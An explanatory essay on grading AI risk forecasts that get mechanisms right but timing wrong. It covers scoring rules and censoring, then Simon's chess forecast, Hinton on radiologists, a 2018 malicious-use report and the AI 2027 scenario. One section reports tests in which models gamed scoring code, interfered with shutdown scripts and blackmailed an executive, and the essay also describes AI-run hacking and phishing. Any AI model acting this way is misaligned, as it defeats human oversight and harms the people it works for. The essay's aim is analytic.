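# Scoring AI risk forecasts that get mechanisms right but timing wrong

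## What is being judged when the mechanism is right and the date is wrong?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) usually says what will happen and when, and often only one of the two is right. Researchers, company leaders and campaigners have published many forecasts of AI risk, meaning the harms and upheavals that AI may bring, and readers go back to the old ones to decide whom to trust about the next. A forecaster can correctly explain why a failure will occur but put it years too early or too late. The forecast's mechanism is its explanation of why and how the event will happen. A timing miss is a forecast of an event that does happen, but well before or after the stated date.

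Recent AI forecasts have more often predicted progress too late than too early, though the more familiar timing error is a warning whose date passes without the event. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. AI researchers, Todd himself and the "superforecasters" with the best records in forecasting tournaments had nearly all expected slower progress. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and what they predicted within six months tended to arrive within six to 18. A method for judging timing errors therefore has to work both for predicted dates that are too early and for those that are too late.

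### The five parts of a forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster in early 2024 gives a 70% chance that an AI agent will carry out most of a serious computer intrusion by the end of 2025, because agents will be able to chain tools. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions by itself. Chaining tools means using one piece of software after another, with each step building on the last, without a person directing every step.

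The event is the intrusion, the mechanism is tool chaining, the date is the end of 2025 and the probability is 70%. A forecast can also have a condition, which forecasters often leave unstated, as this one did. She presumably assumed that companies would keep selling capable agents to the public. If governments had banned such sales in 2024, an explicit condition would have settled whether her forecast still applied. Without one, she would want to say that it didn't, and her critics would want to object that she was adding an escape clause.

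Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, described pundits who offer a vivid scenario without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy (Edge, 2015). In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame "absurd", but explain that sensible people make such forecasts because they and their audience share a rough sense of the period in question (excerpted in Econlib, 2015). As time passes, both forget that period, so a forecaster who gets the timing wrong can sincerely remember a looser date than the one she had in mind.

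Giving a probability in words rather than numbers is no better than giving none. The same book describes a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose team had agreed on the phrase, asked each analyst what odds the phrase stood for. The answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

A forecast date means little without a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title as the prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians (the date by which a forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. A forecaster can consistently give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think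 the event will more likely than not come after 2027. If it hasn't happened when 2028 begins, whether she has "missed" depends on whether she was offering her most likely year or her median.

The word "because" in the invented forecast causes a similar problem. The 70% could be the probability of an intrusion by any route, or only of one that happens through tool chaining. On the ordinary reading it covers any route, so the forecast gives the mechanism as a reason but assigns it no separate probability.

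### Deciding what happened

Before anyone can score the forecast, someone has to decide whether the event occurred. Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding this. A researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had trouble grading old long-range forecasts that lacked such criteria, because vague wording can make it difficult or impossible to judge accuracy afterwards.

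The phrase "most of a serious intrusion" is hard to apply to a real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected an operation in mid-September 2025 in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Both sides could be right, depending on what a grader counts. Anthropic says people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, so a grader who counts actions would say that the AI did most of the work, and a grader who counts important decisions might not. Graders could also disagree about whether the intrusion was "serious", because the attackers tried roughly thirty targets and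 succeeded in a small number of cases.

The criteria also need to specify whether the date of an event or the date of its discovery counts. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and published its account in November. If an intrusion had taken place in December 2025 and come to light the following March, graders who met on New Year's Day would have marked the forecast as failed. Without a rule on which date counts, they would have had to reverse themselves.

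### Four ways the forecast can turn out

Now suppose that good criteria exist, set the real case aside, and vary the outcome.

In October 2025 an agent breaks into a hospital network by running a chain of tools, much as the forecaster described. The event happens on time and by the stated mechanism, so nobody has grounds to dispute the forecast.

Or the same intrusion happens in the same way, but in March 2027. The forecaster has made a timing miss, because the event happened by the stated mechanism but later than forecast.

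An intrusion could also come in October 2025 by a route she never mentioned. The hospital has given its own AI assistant full access to patient records, and an outsider's message gets the assistant to send them out in a single step. The event happens on time, but the mechanism she described plays no part in it. Forecasters have little reason to bring up such cases, since each counts as a success. Yet this case is weaker evidence than the late intrusion of 2027 that the forecaster understood what was going on.

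In the remaining case, no such intrusion has occurred by the end of 2025. On that day, the grader cannot tell whether the forecast will turn into a late success in 2027 or the event will never happen. The grader knows only that the event has not happened yet, which statisticians call censoring. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) deals with this problem for floods and strong winds. It treats "never" as an event time of infinity, and a grader who stops at a fixed date sees the same thing whether the true time is one day past that date or infinite. No one can therefore establish at the deadline that a forecast was wrong only on timing, because that is true only if the event later happens.

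Grading only the forecasts whose events have already happened favours people who predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products wearing out and forecasters predicting when each would fail. They then graded the forecasts after four months, using only the products that had already failed, about a fifth of the total. A forecaster who systematically expected failure too soon scored better than one who had the same information and used it correctly. Judging forecasters by a list of AI warnings that have come true so far introduces the same bias.

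### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

With the date fixed, the invented forecast becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the event happened by 31 December 2025. There is a settled way to score such questions.

The first thing being judged is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. In the Long Now Foundation's (2015) example, a meteorologist's forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on seven of the ten days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration applies to a set of forecasts, not a single one, and a forecaster who honestly says 70% should expect to miss three times in ten. Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Where it rains every other day, someone who says 50% each morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

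A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. It is a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they truly believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write p for the stated probability, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two standard rules, with lower scores better, are:

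Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

A 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens in time and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Its log scores in the two cases are 0.36 and 1.20. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, notes that answering 50% to every question always gives a Brier score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

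Why does the Brier score reward honesty? Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q she will score (1 − p)², and otherwise p², so she expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report. The squared term does, and it is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she inflates her report to 90% to get attention, her expected score is 0.25, no better than if she had reported 50%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result with calculus.

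A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between p and y, rather than its square, fails this test. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when she announces 100%. Hit-or-miss marking, which counts only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, has a milder fault. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that it is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of 50% gets the same score. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 51% and 99% are penalized equally.

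The leftover term q(1 − q) is the score that even a perfect forecaster must expect on an uncertain question, so a mediocre score can come from hard questions. Metaculus made this argument when critics described its record on AI questions as near chance. Its community had averaged 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a worse score than that on any question whose true probability lay between 30% and 70%.

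The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. Under the Brier score, one failed forecast at 99% receives about the same total penalty as two failed forecasts at 70%, 0.98 either way. Under the log score, the penalty is 4.61 for the forecast at 99% and 2.41 for the pair, and a failed forecast at 100% receives an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel add that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule can affect who ranks higher. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. Published Brier scores also come on two scales. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32. She would score 0.16 on the scale used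 above, because the AI Impacts scale adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the score.

Here is how the four outcomes score at the end of 2025:

| Outcome | Event by the deadline? | Stated mechanism at work? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, by tool chaining | Yes | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| On time, by another route | Yes | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Late, by tool chaining | No | Yes, in 2027 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
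| Not yet | No | Unknown | 0.49 | 1.20 |

Neither score depends on the mechanism. A forecast gets the same score whether the intrusion happens one day after the deadline or never. Neither fact is a defect in the scoring rules, because the question was only whether the event would happen by the deadline. Other scores, for forecasts that spread their probability over many dates, do take into account how late an event was.

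### The dispute

Some people agree with the table that a forecaster who names a date and misses it was wrong, even if the causal story was good. They argue that a date makes errors detectable, and that if forecasters may reply "it is still coming", no amount of waiting can count against them. A missed date also harms people who planned around it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this kind of criticism in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, after one of the scenario's creators moved his own dates back, and complained that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". Others think the mechanism was the informative part all along. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons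 in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years. On this view, predicting that a technology is coming can be much easier than predicting when. Todd's own record offers some support. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have, although several of the capability levels he tentatively projected for the end of 2026 proved too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, score their scenario's numerical predictions by how fast events are moving relative to the story, which treats lateness as a matter of degree.

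The Szilard example defends only forecasters who decline to name a year, because he gave no date that he could miss. Somebody who wrote "70% by the end of 2025" made a further claim, and 0.49 is a fair penalty for it. It is harder to say whether she should also get credit for the mechanism, because credit is worth something only if she could have failed to earn it. For that, her forecast needed a second set of resolution criteria, stating what evidence would show that tool chaining caused the outcome, and a probability to go with them, but it included neither.

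## Which older AI predictions fit the pattern?

Forecasters rarely explain how to check their mechanism, so anyone grading an old prediction has to work that out from the reasons given at the time. Four well-known predictions from before 2020 include enough of those reasons to try. Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion, probably the most famous of the four, is a poor example of getting the mechanism right and the timing wrong, and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI is a better one.

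### A chess champion within ten years

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, which Simon delivered as a speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the following ten years. Simon, an economist and psychologist, and Allen Newell, a computer scientist, had already written one of the first AI programs. Their first prediction was that a digital computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). This forecast had a deadline and a condition but no probability.

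The prediction's mechanism was heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose which possibilities to examine. Chess players need such rules because nobody can examine every line of play. In Stewart's interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), Simon explained that with about 20 possible moves a turn, three turns already give 8,000 positions, yet grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. They examine only the promising moves. Simon and Newell expected computers to succeed in much the same way. Their main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in logic by selective search. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

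Critics objected at once. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up the mathematician Richard Bellman's opinion of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In a tribute on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Hans Berliner, who later worked on chess programs, recalled that he laughed when he read about the program behind the forecast, which had never played a tournament game.

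IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, 39 and a half years after the speech. The prediction was plainly about playing strength, though a strict grader could object that the match was not for the title.

Three years earlier, Simon had told Stewart that he was off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years instead of 10, which gave exactly the right year. His excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. This explains only the date, and unlike the clause about the rules, the condition was not part of the prediction. He added it only after the deadline had passed.

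The cause is harder to settle. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, disagreed among themselves about it. Yasser Seirawan, a chess grandmaster, credited brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed had only doubled since then. If a program follows b moves at each turn, looking d turns further ahead multiplies the work by b to the power d, so doubling the speed buys

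d = ln 2 / ln b

extra turns. Simon and Munakata put b at four or five, which makes d about half a turn. Kasparov and the watching grandmasters had noticed a much larger change in how the machine played, so better knowledge must have produced most of the improvement.

That calculation explains one year's progress well, but it doesn't show that a machine looking at a hundred positions per move could have beaten Kasparov. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, listed a special search chip, massively parallel hardware and search extensions among the reasons for its success, along with a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Simon seems to have been less sure in private. Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, remembers him as pleased with the result but disappointed that brute force had achieved it.

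Selective search succeeded sixty years after the speech. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes this as "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Berliner was right to laugh in 1957, but he misjudged what came later when he doubted that anyone would ever try to build a human-style player once brute force had won. However, AlphaZero's neural network had learned which moves deserved attention, whereas Simon and Newell's chess program used rules written by people.

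Simon and Newell were therefore right about the event, but it took four times as long as they predicted, and they were mostly wrong about the cause of the win that fulfilled their forecast. A generous grader could give them some credit on the cause because of AlphaZero, although by then computers had been beating world champions for twenty years.

### An important new theorem

Simon never conceded that the second prediction, about mathematics, had failed. In 1994 he said that everything except the chess prediction had come true within the ten years, allowing for a quibble about the word "most" in the psychology prediction, but his wording had changed by then.

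| Subject | The 1957 speech | Simon's version in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer would compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | Most theories will be computer programs "or qualitative statements" | Most theories would be computer programs |

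The mathematics and music predictions had become easier to fulfil, but the psychology one had become harder, since a theory in ordinary words would have satisfied the original. As evidence for the music prediction, Simon cited the *Illiac Suite*, which two researchers at the University of Illinois had composed with a computer, and a later work of theirs. He had played the recordings to several professional musicians, who found them interesting. But he already had some of this evidence when he made the prediction. In the 1957 speech, he told his audience that the Illinois computer composed music and that a competent judge found it "aesthetically interesting".

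He named no theorem in the interview. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* reviewed the candidates several decades after the speech and concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Computers had proved well-known results and, separately, had made important conjectures. In 1996, for example, a program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof that settled a question about the laws of logic, but the question had been posed by people, and several great mathematicians had already failed to answer it.

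The same difficulty affects a much bigger result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified it.

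The theorem is clearly important, but whether a computer "discovered" it is debatable, since the hypothesis dates from 1859. Sources also differ on who solved it. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Claude, while Williams's headline credits the mathematician. Under Simon's looser 1994 wording, a grader could say the prediction came true in 1996 or even earlier, depending on what counts as significant. A grader who insists on a famous theorem would say 2026, which is 69 years after the speech rather than the predicted ten. On the strictest reading, which requires the computer to think of the statement too, the Riemann proof doesn't count.

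Forecasters in 2026 made the opposite error about the same kind of event. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Now that there is a proof, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

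Simon never regretted his predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Berliner remembered a different defence, that such predictions were good for science because they "galvanized the field" toward important goals. Predictions may have that effect even when they are inaccurate, but in his interview and email Simon claimed that his were accurate.

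### Reading scans and replacing radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his prediction about radiologists in 2016. He was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. MRI Questions' *Is the singularity near* quotes him more fully than most accounts do. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

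The second date makes the forecast hard to grade. "Completely obvious" suggests a probability near 100% for 2021, and "might be ten" lowers it by an unspecified amount. Quoting only the five years makes him look worse than he was, but his defenders can't treat ten years as the real forecast, since he offered it as the slow case.

Hinton's stated mechanism was that a neural network was "going to get a lot more experience" than a radiologist, presumably because it can train on more scans than anyone sees in a career. This is a reason to expect better image reading but not, by itself, fewer radiologists. For that, reading images would have to make up most of the job, hospitals would have to trust the software without a doctor, regulators would have to allow it, and demand for scans would have to stay roughly the same as readings got cheaper, none of which Hinton mentioned.

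Many listeners still heard a prediction about jobs. A resident physician writing in The New Republic remembered Hinton as having predicted that the physician's job would be obsolete by now. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training people. Gans recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage pushed back, and that the reasoning seemed compelling at the time.

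By 2025, the number of radiologists had increased. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, which implies about 260 then. The American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by another 26% over 30 years.

Hinton replied in May 2025, telling the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In The Decoder's account, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

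The narrower reading fits the reason he gave in 2016, since experience with scans is relevant to image analysis, but not his advice. If software were going to improve image reading and leave the rest of the job to doctors, there was no obvious reason to stop training them.

The ten years ended in autumn 2026. In a forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one reader had proposed testing whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by then, leaving aside legal requirements for a trained physician. Another replied that much of radiology consists of image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate. Hinton had set no test in 2016, and the one he chose in 2025 differs from both of these.

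The evidence favours Hinton on some image-reading tasks. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. The trial does not show how the software would perform alone. Since 2022, however, a European licence has allowed one product to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A fair verdict on image reading is that Hinton was right about the cause but five years was too short, and that whether ten was enough depends on which scans a grader picks.

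AI has not replaced radiologists as of the end of 2026, so the claim about jobs is still censored and can't yet be defended as "wrong on timing". So far the number of radiologists has grown, contrary to the prediction. How much harm following his advice would have done is a separate question from whether he was right.

### Hacking, phishing and forged media

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. The report covers only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023.

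The predicted mechanism was specific enough to test. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people with a crude attack and reaching a few with a tailored one, because tailoring takes skilled labour. If software can do that labour, the attacker no longer has to choose. The clearest case is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches one person and writes a message designed to fool them.

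A 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues comes close to testing this mechanism directly. They sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic message, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for a message by human experts and 54% for one that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The AI system matched the experts without their labour, as the mechanism requires. Because the recipients were study volunteers, the result shows that the method works but not how often criminals use it. ChatGPT made fluent, tailored writing available to anyone in November 2022, three months before the five years ended.

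Forged media also arrived on time, at first in small or clumsy forms. In 2019 criminals reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to trick a British energy company out of about €220,000. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Brundage and colleagues had imagined highly realistic forged videos of state leaders, but this one fooled few people. More convincing cases came just after the period. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake versions of his colleagues. In the same month, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

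Automated hacking took longer. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected a month later came about two and a half years after the end of the period. In that campaign, AI did most of the work and people made a few critical decisions. This division of labour is good evidence for the mechanism, because the software did the time-consuming work that had previously limited how many targets a skilled team could attack.

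The report did well on causes in all three areas. If its five-year period is read as a deadline for attacks, its timing was roughly right for phishing and forged media, but hacking came two or three years late. Strictly, though, the period applied to technologies, which only had to be plausible, and a technology can be plausible in 2023 without anyone using it for a crime until 2025. That makes the report hard to fault on timing, and for the same reason it deserves only modest credit for the attacks that did come within the period.

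The choice of these three areas also makes the paper's record look better than it is. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates physical attacks with a story about a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry and kills the minister. The paper gives this story no probability, but a grader who counts the fake videos of politicians as a success should score the robot story too.

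### Warnings with no date

The oldest warnings about AI going wrong have a clear mechanism but no date. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, warned in *Science* in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that their users had better be sure the machine has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A system that scores well on the imitation but misses the real purpose is gaming its objective.

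Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) adds a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown. A machine built to win at chess can't win if somebody switches it off, so without special precautions a capable chess robot "will resist being turned off", even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Tests have repeatedly found AI models gaming their scoring. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with or exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, instead of writing a faster program as asked, it found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. On a larger set of software tasks the rate was below 1%. METR noted that the model could see how the scoring worked on the first set,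 which made gaming more likely.

Gaming has also appeared in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The new signal rewarded approval as a substitute for helpfulness, which is very close to what Wiener described. A grader can therefore say that the predicted cause of gaming produced the predicted effect in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

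The evidence on shutdown comes mostly from staged tests. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown script so that it could continue. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

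In a study published that June, Anthropic gave models control of email at an invented company and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

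These results match the behaviour Omohundro described, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation. His robot resists because it works out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. A language model could interfere with a shutdown script for that reason, or because its training rewarded finishing tasks and getting round obstacles, or because it misread which instruction came first. The drop from 79 runs to 7 suggests that unclear instructions explain much of the interference, though they don't explain the remaining 7 runs.

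Like Szilard on nuclear weapons, Wiener gave no date, so his timing can't be scored. His warning was 65 years old when OpenAI withdrew its update, and it would have been no more wrong after 100. His contemporary I.J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, did give dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. He expected such machines to set off an explosion of progress by designing better ones. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, also found that in 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years. Good can be marked wrong on each of these dates, but Wiener shouldn't get credit for avoiding this by giving none.

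The warnings are conditional on capability, so a grader can check whether the effect appears once systems are capable enough. If very capable systems never behaved this way, that would be evidence against the warnings. Unfortunately, none of the three authors said how capable a system has to be.

One of Bostrom's thought experiments, as Williams retells it, concerns an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without doing this, but critics and defenders of Bostrom's warning can both claim the result because nobody decided in advance what such a proof would mean. A critic could count it against the warning. A defender would reply that Bostrom was writing about a superintelligent agent with nothing to restrain it, so his condition has not been met. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing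 advocate of AI safety, went further and called the proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the possibility that skill at proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### Which predictions people remember

Four cases can show that these outcomes happen, but not how often, because they aren't a random sample. People remember Simon's chess forecast because he was eminent, precise and badly wrong about the date, and Wiener's because later events made him look prescient. Forecasts that were vague, dull or roughly right are much less likely to be remembered.

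Even systematic collections of forecasts have a selection problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The researchers who assembled the collection moved in some of the same circles, and he suspected that people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

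Some of the remembered predictions are also distorted. Simon's 1960 line that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" is often cited as early hype, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is believable because the article contains several plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. The quotation is therefore a poor basis for scoring his forecasts.

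A survey avoids part of the problem because it also records the views of people who would never have volunteered a prediction. The earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when they expected computers to have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, or after 2022.

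## How have forecasts of the present AI transition been graded?

Simon and Hinton looked back on their predictions in interviews years later. Some of today's forecasters publish scorecards while their forecasts are still running, and the most detailed ones cover *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues released this scenario in April 2025, and they use the pace of events so far to adjust its remaining dates.

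The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first AI agents are clumsy and few people use them. By early 2026 AI is making OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. During 2027 AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research, and by about the end of the year it reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best people at every mental task. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

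### Turning lateness into a speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method in four steps. Write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, estimate their speed and shift the later dates to match. The estimated speed is the pace multiplier:

pace = time the story takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes to reach it

Both times start at publication. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI did not reach that figure until October, after six months. The pace is therefore between 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 and 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, depending on whether "June" means the first or last day of the month.

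Lifland put the authors' own figure at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. By then, a few months after the grading, he thought valuation was about on trend, close to the story's $1 trillion for April 2026. A private company's official valuation stays the same between funding rounds and then jumps, so this metric looks worst just before a round and best just after one.

To shift a date, the forecasters stretch the time since publication:

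new date = publication + (story date − publication) ÷ pace

In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 0.75 times the story's pace, that would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years, which moves the date to around the end of July 2027.

Readers learn more from the speed of progress relative to a forecast than from the delay. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that by late September 2025 every prediction for August had essentially come true, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. But August was only four months after the forecast was published, as a reader pointed out, so progress was 20 to 25% slower than forecast. If it stayed 20% slower, an event forecast for 21 months after publication would come about five months late.

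### The authors' two gradings

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Results varied widely by metric. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the story had a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

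The 65% also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual numerical predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They reasonably preferred the category figures, though these were less flattering, because they consider computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than the other areas.

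Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate in August to roughly 70 to 90%. Putting each of these figures into the date formula gives the following:

| Pace | Source of the figure | AI takes over coding (story: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (story: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest category average | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
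| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of single predictions | End of July 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of single predictions | End of April 2027 | July 2028 |
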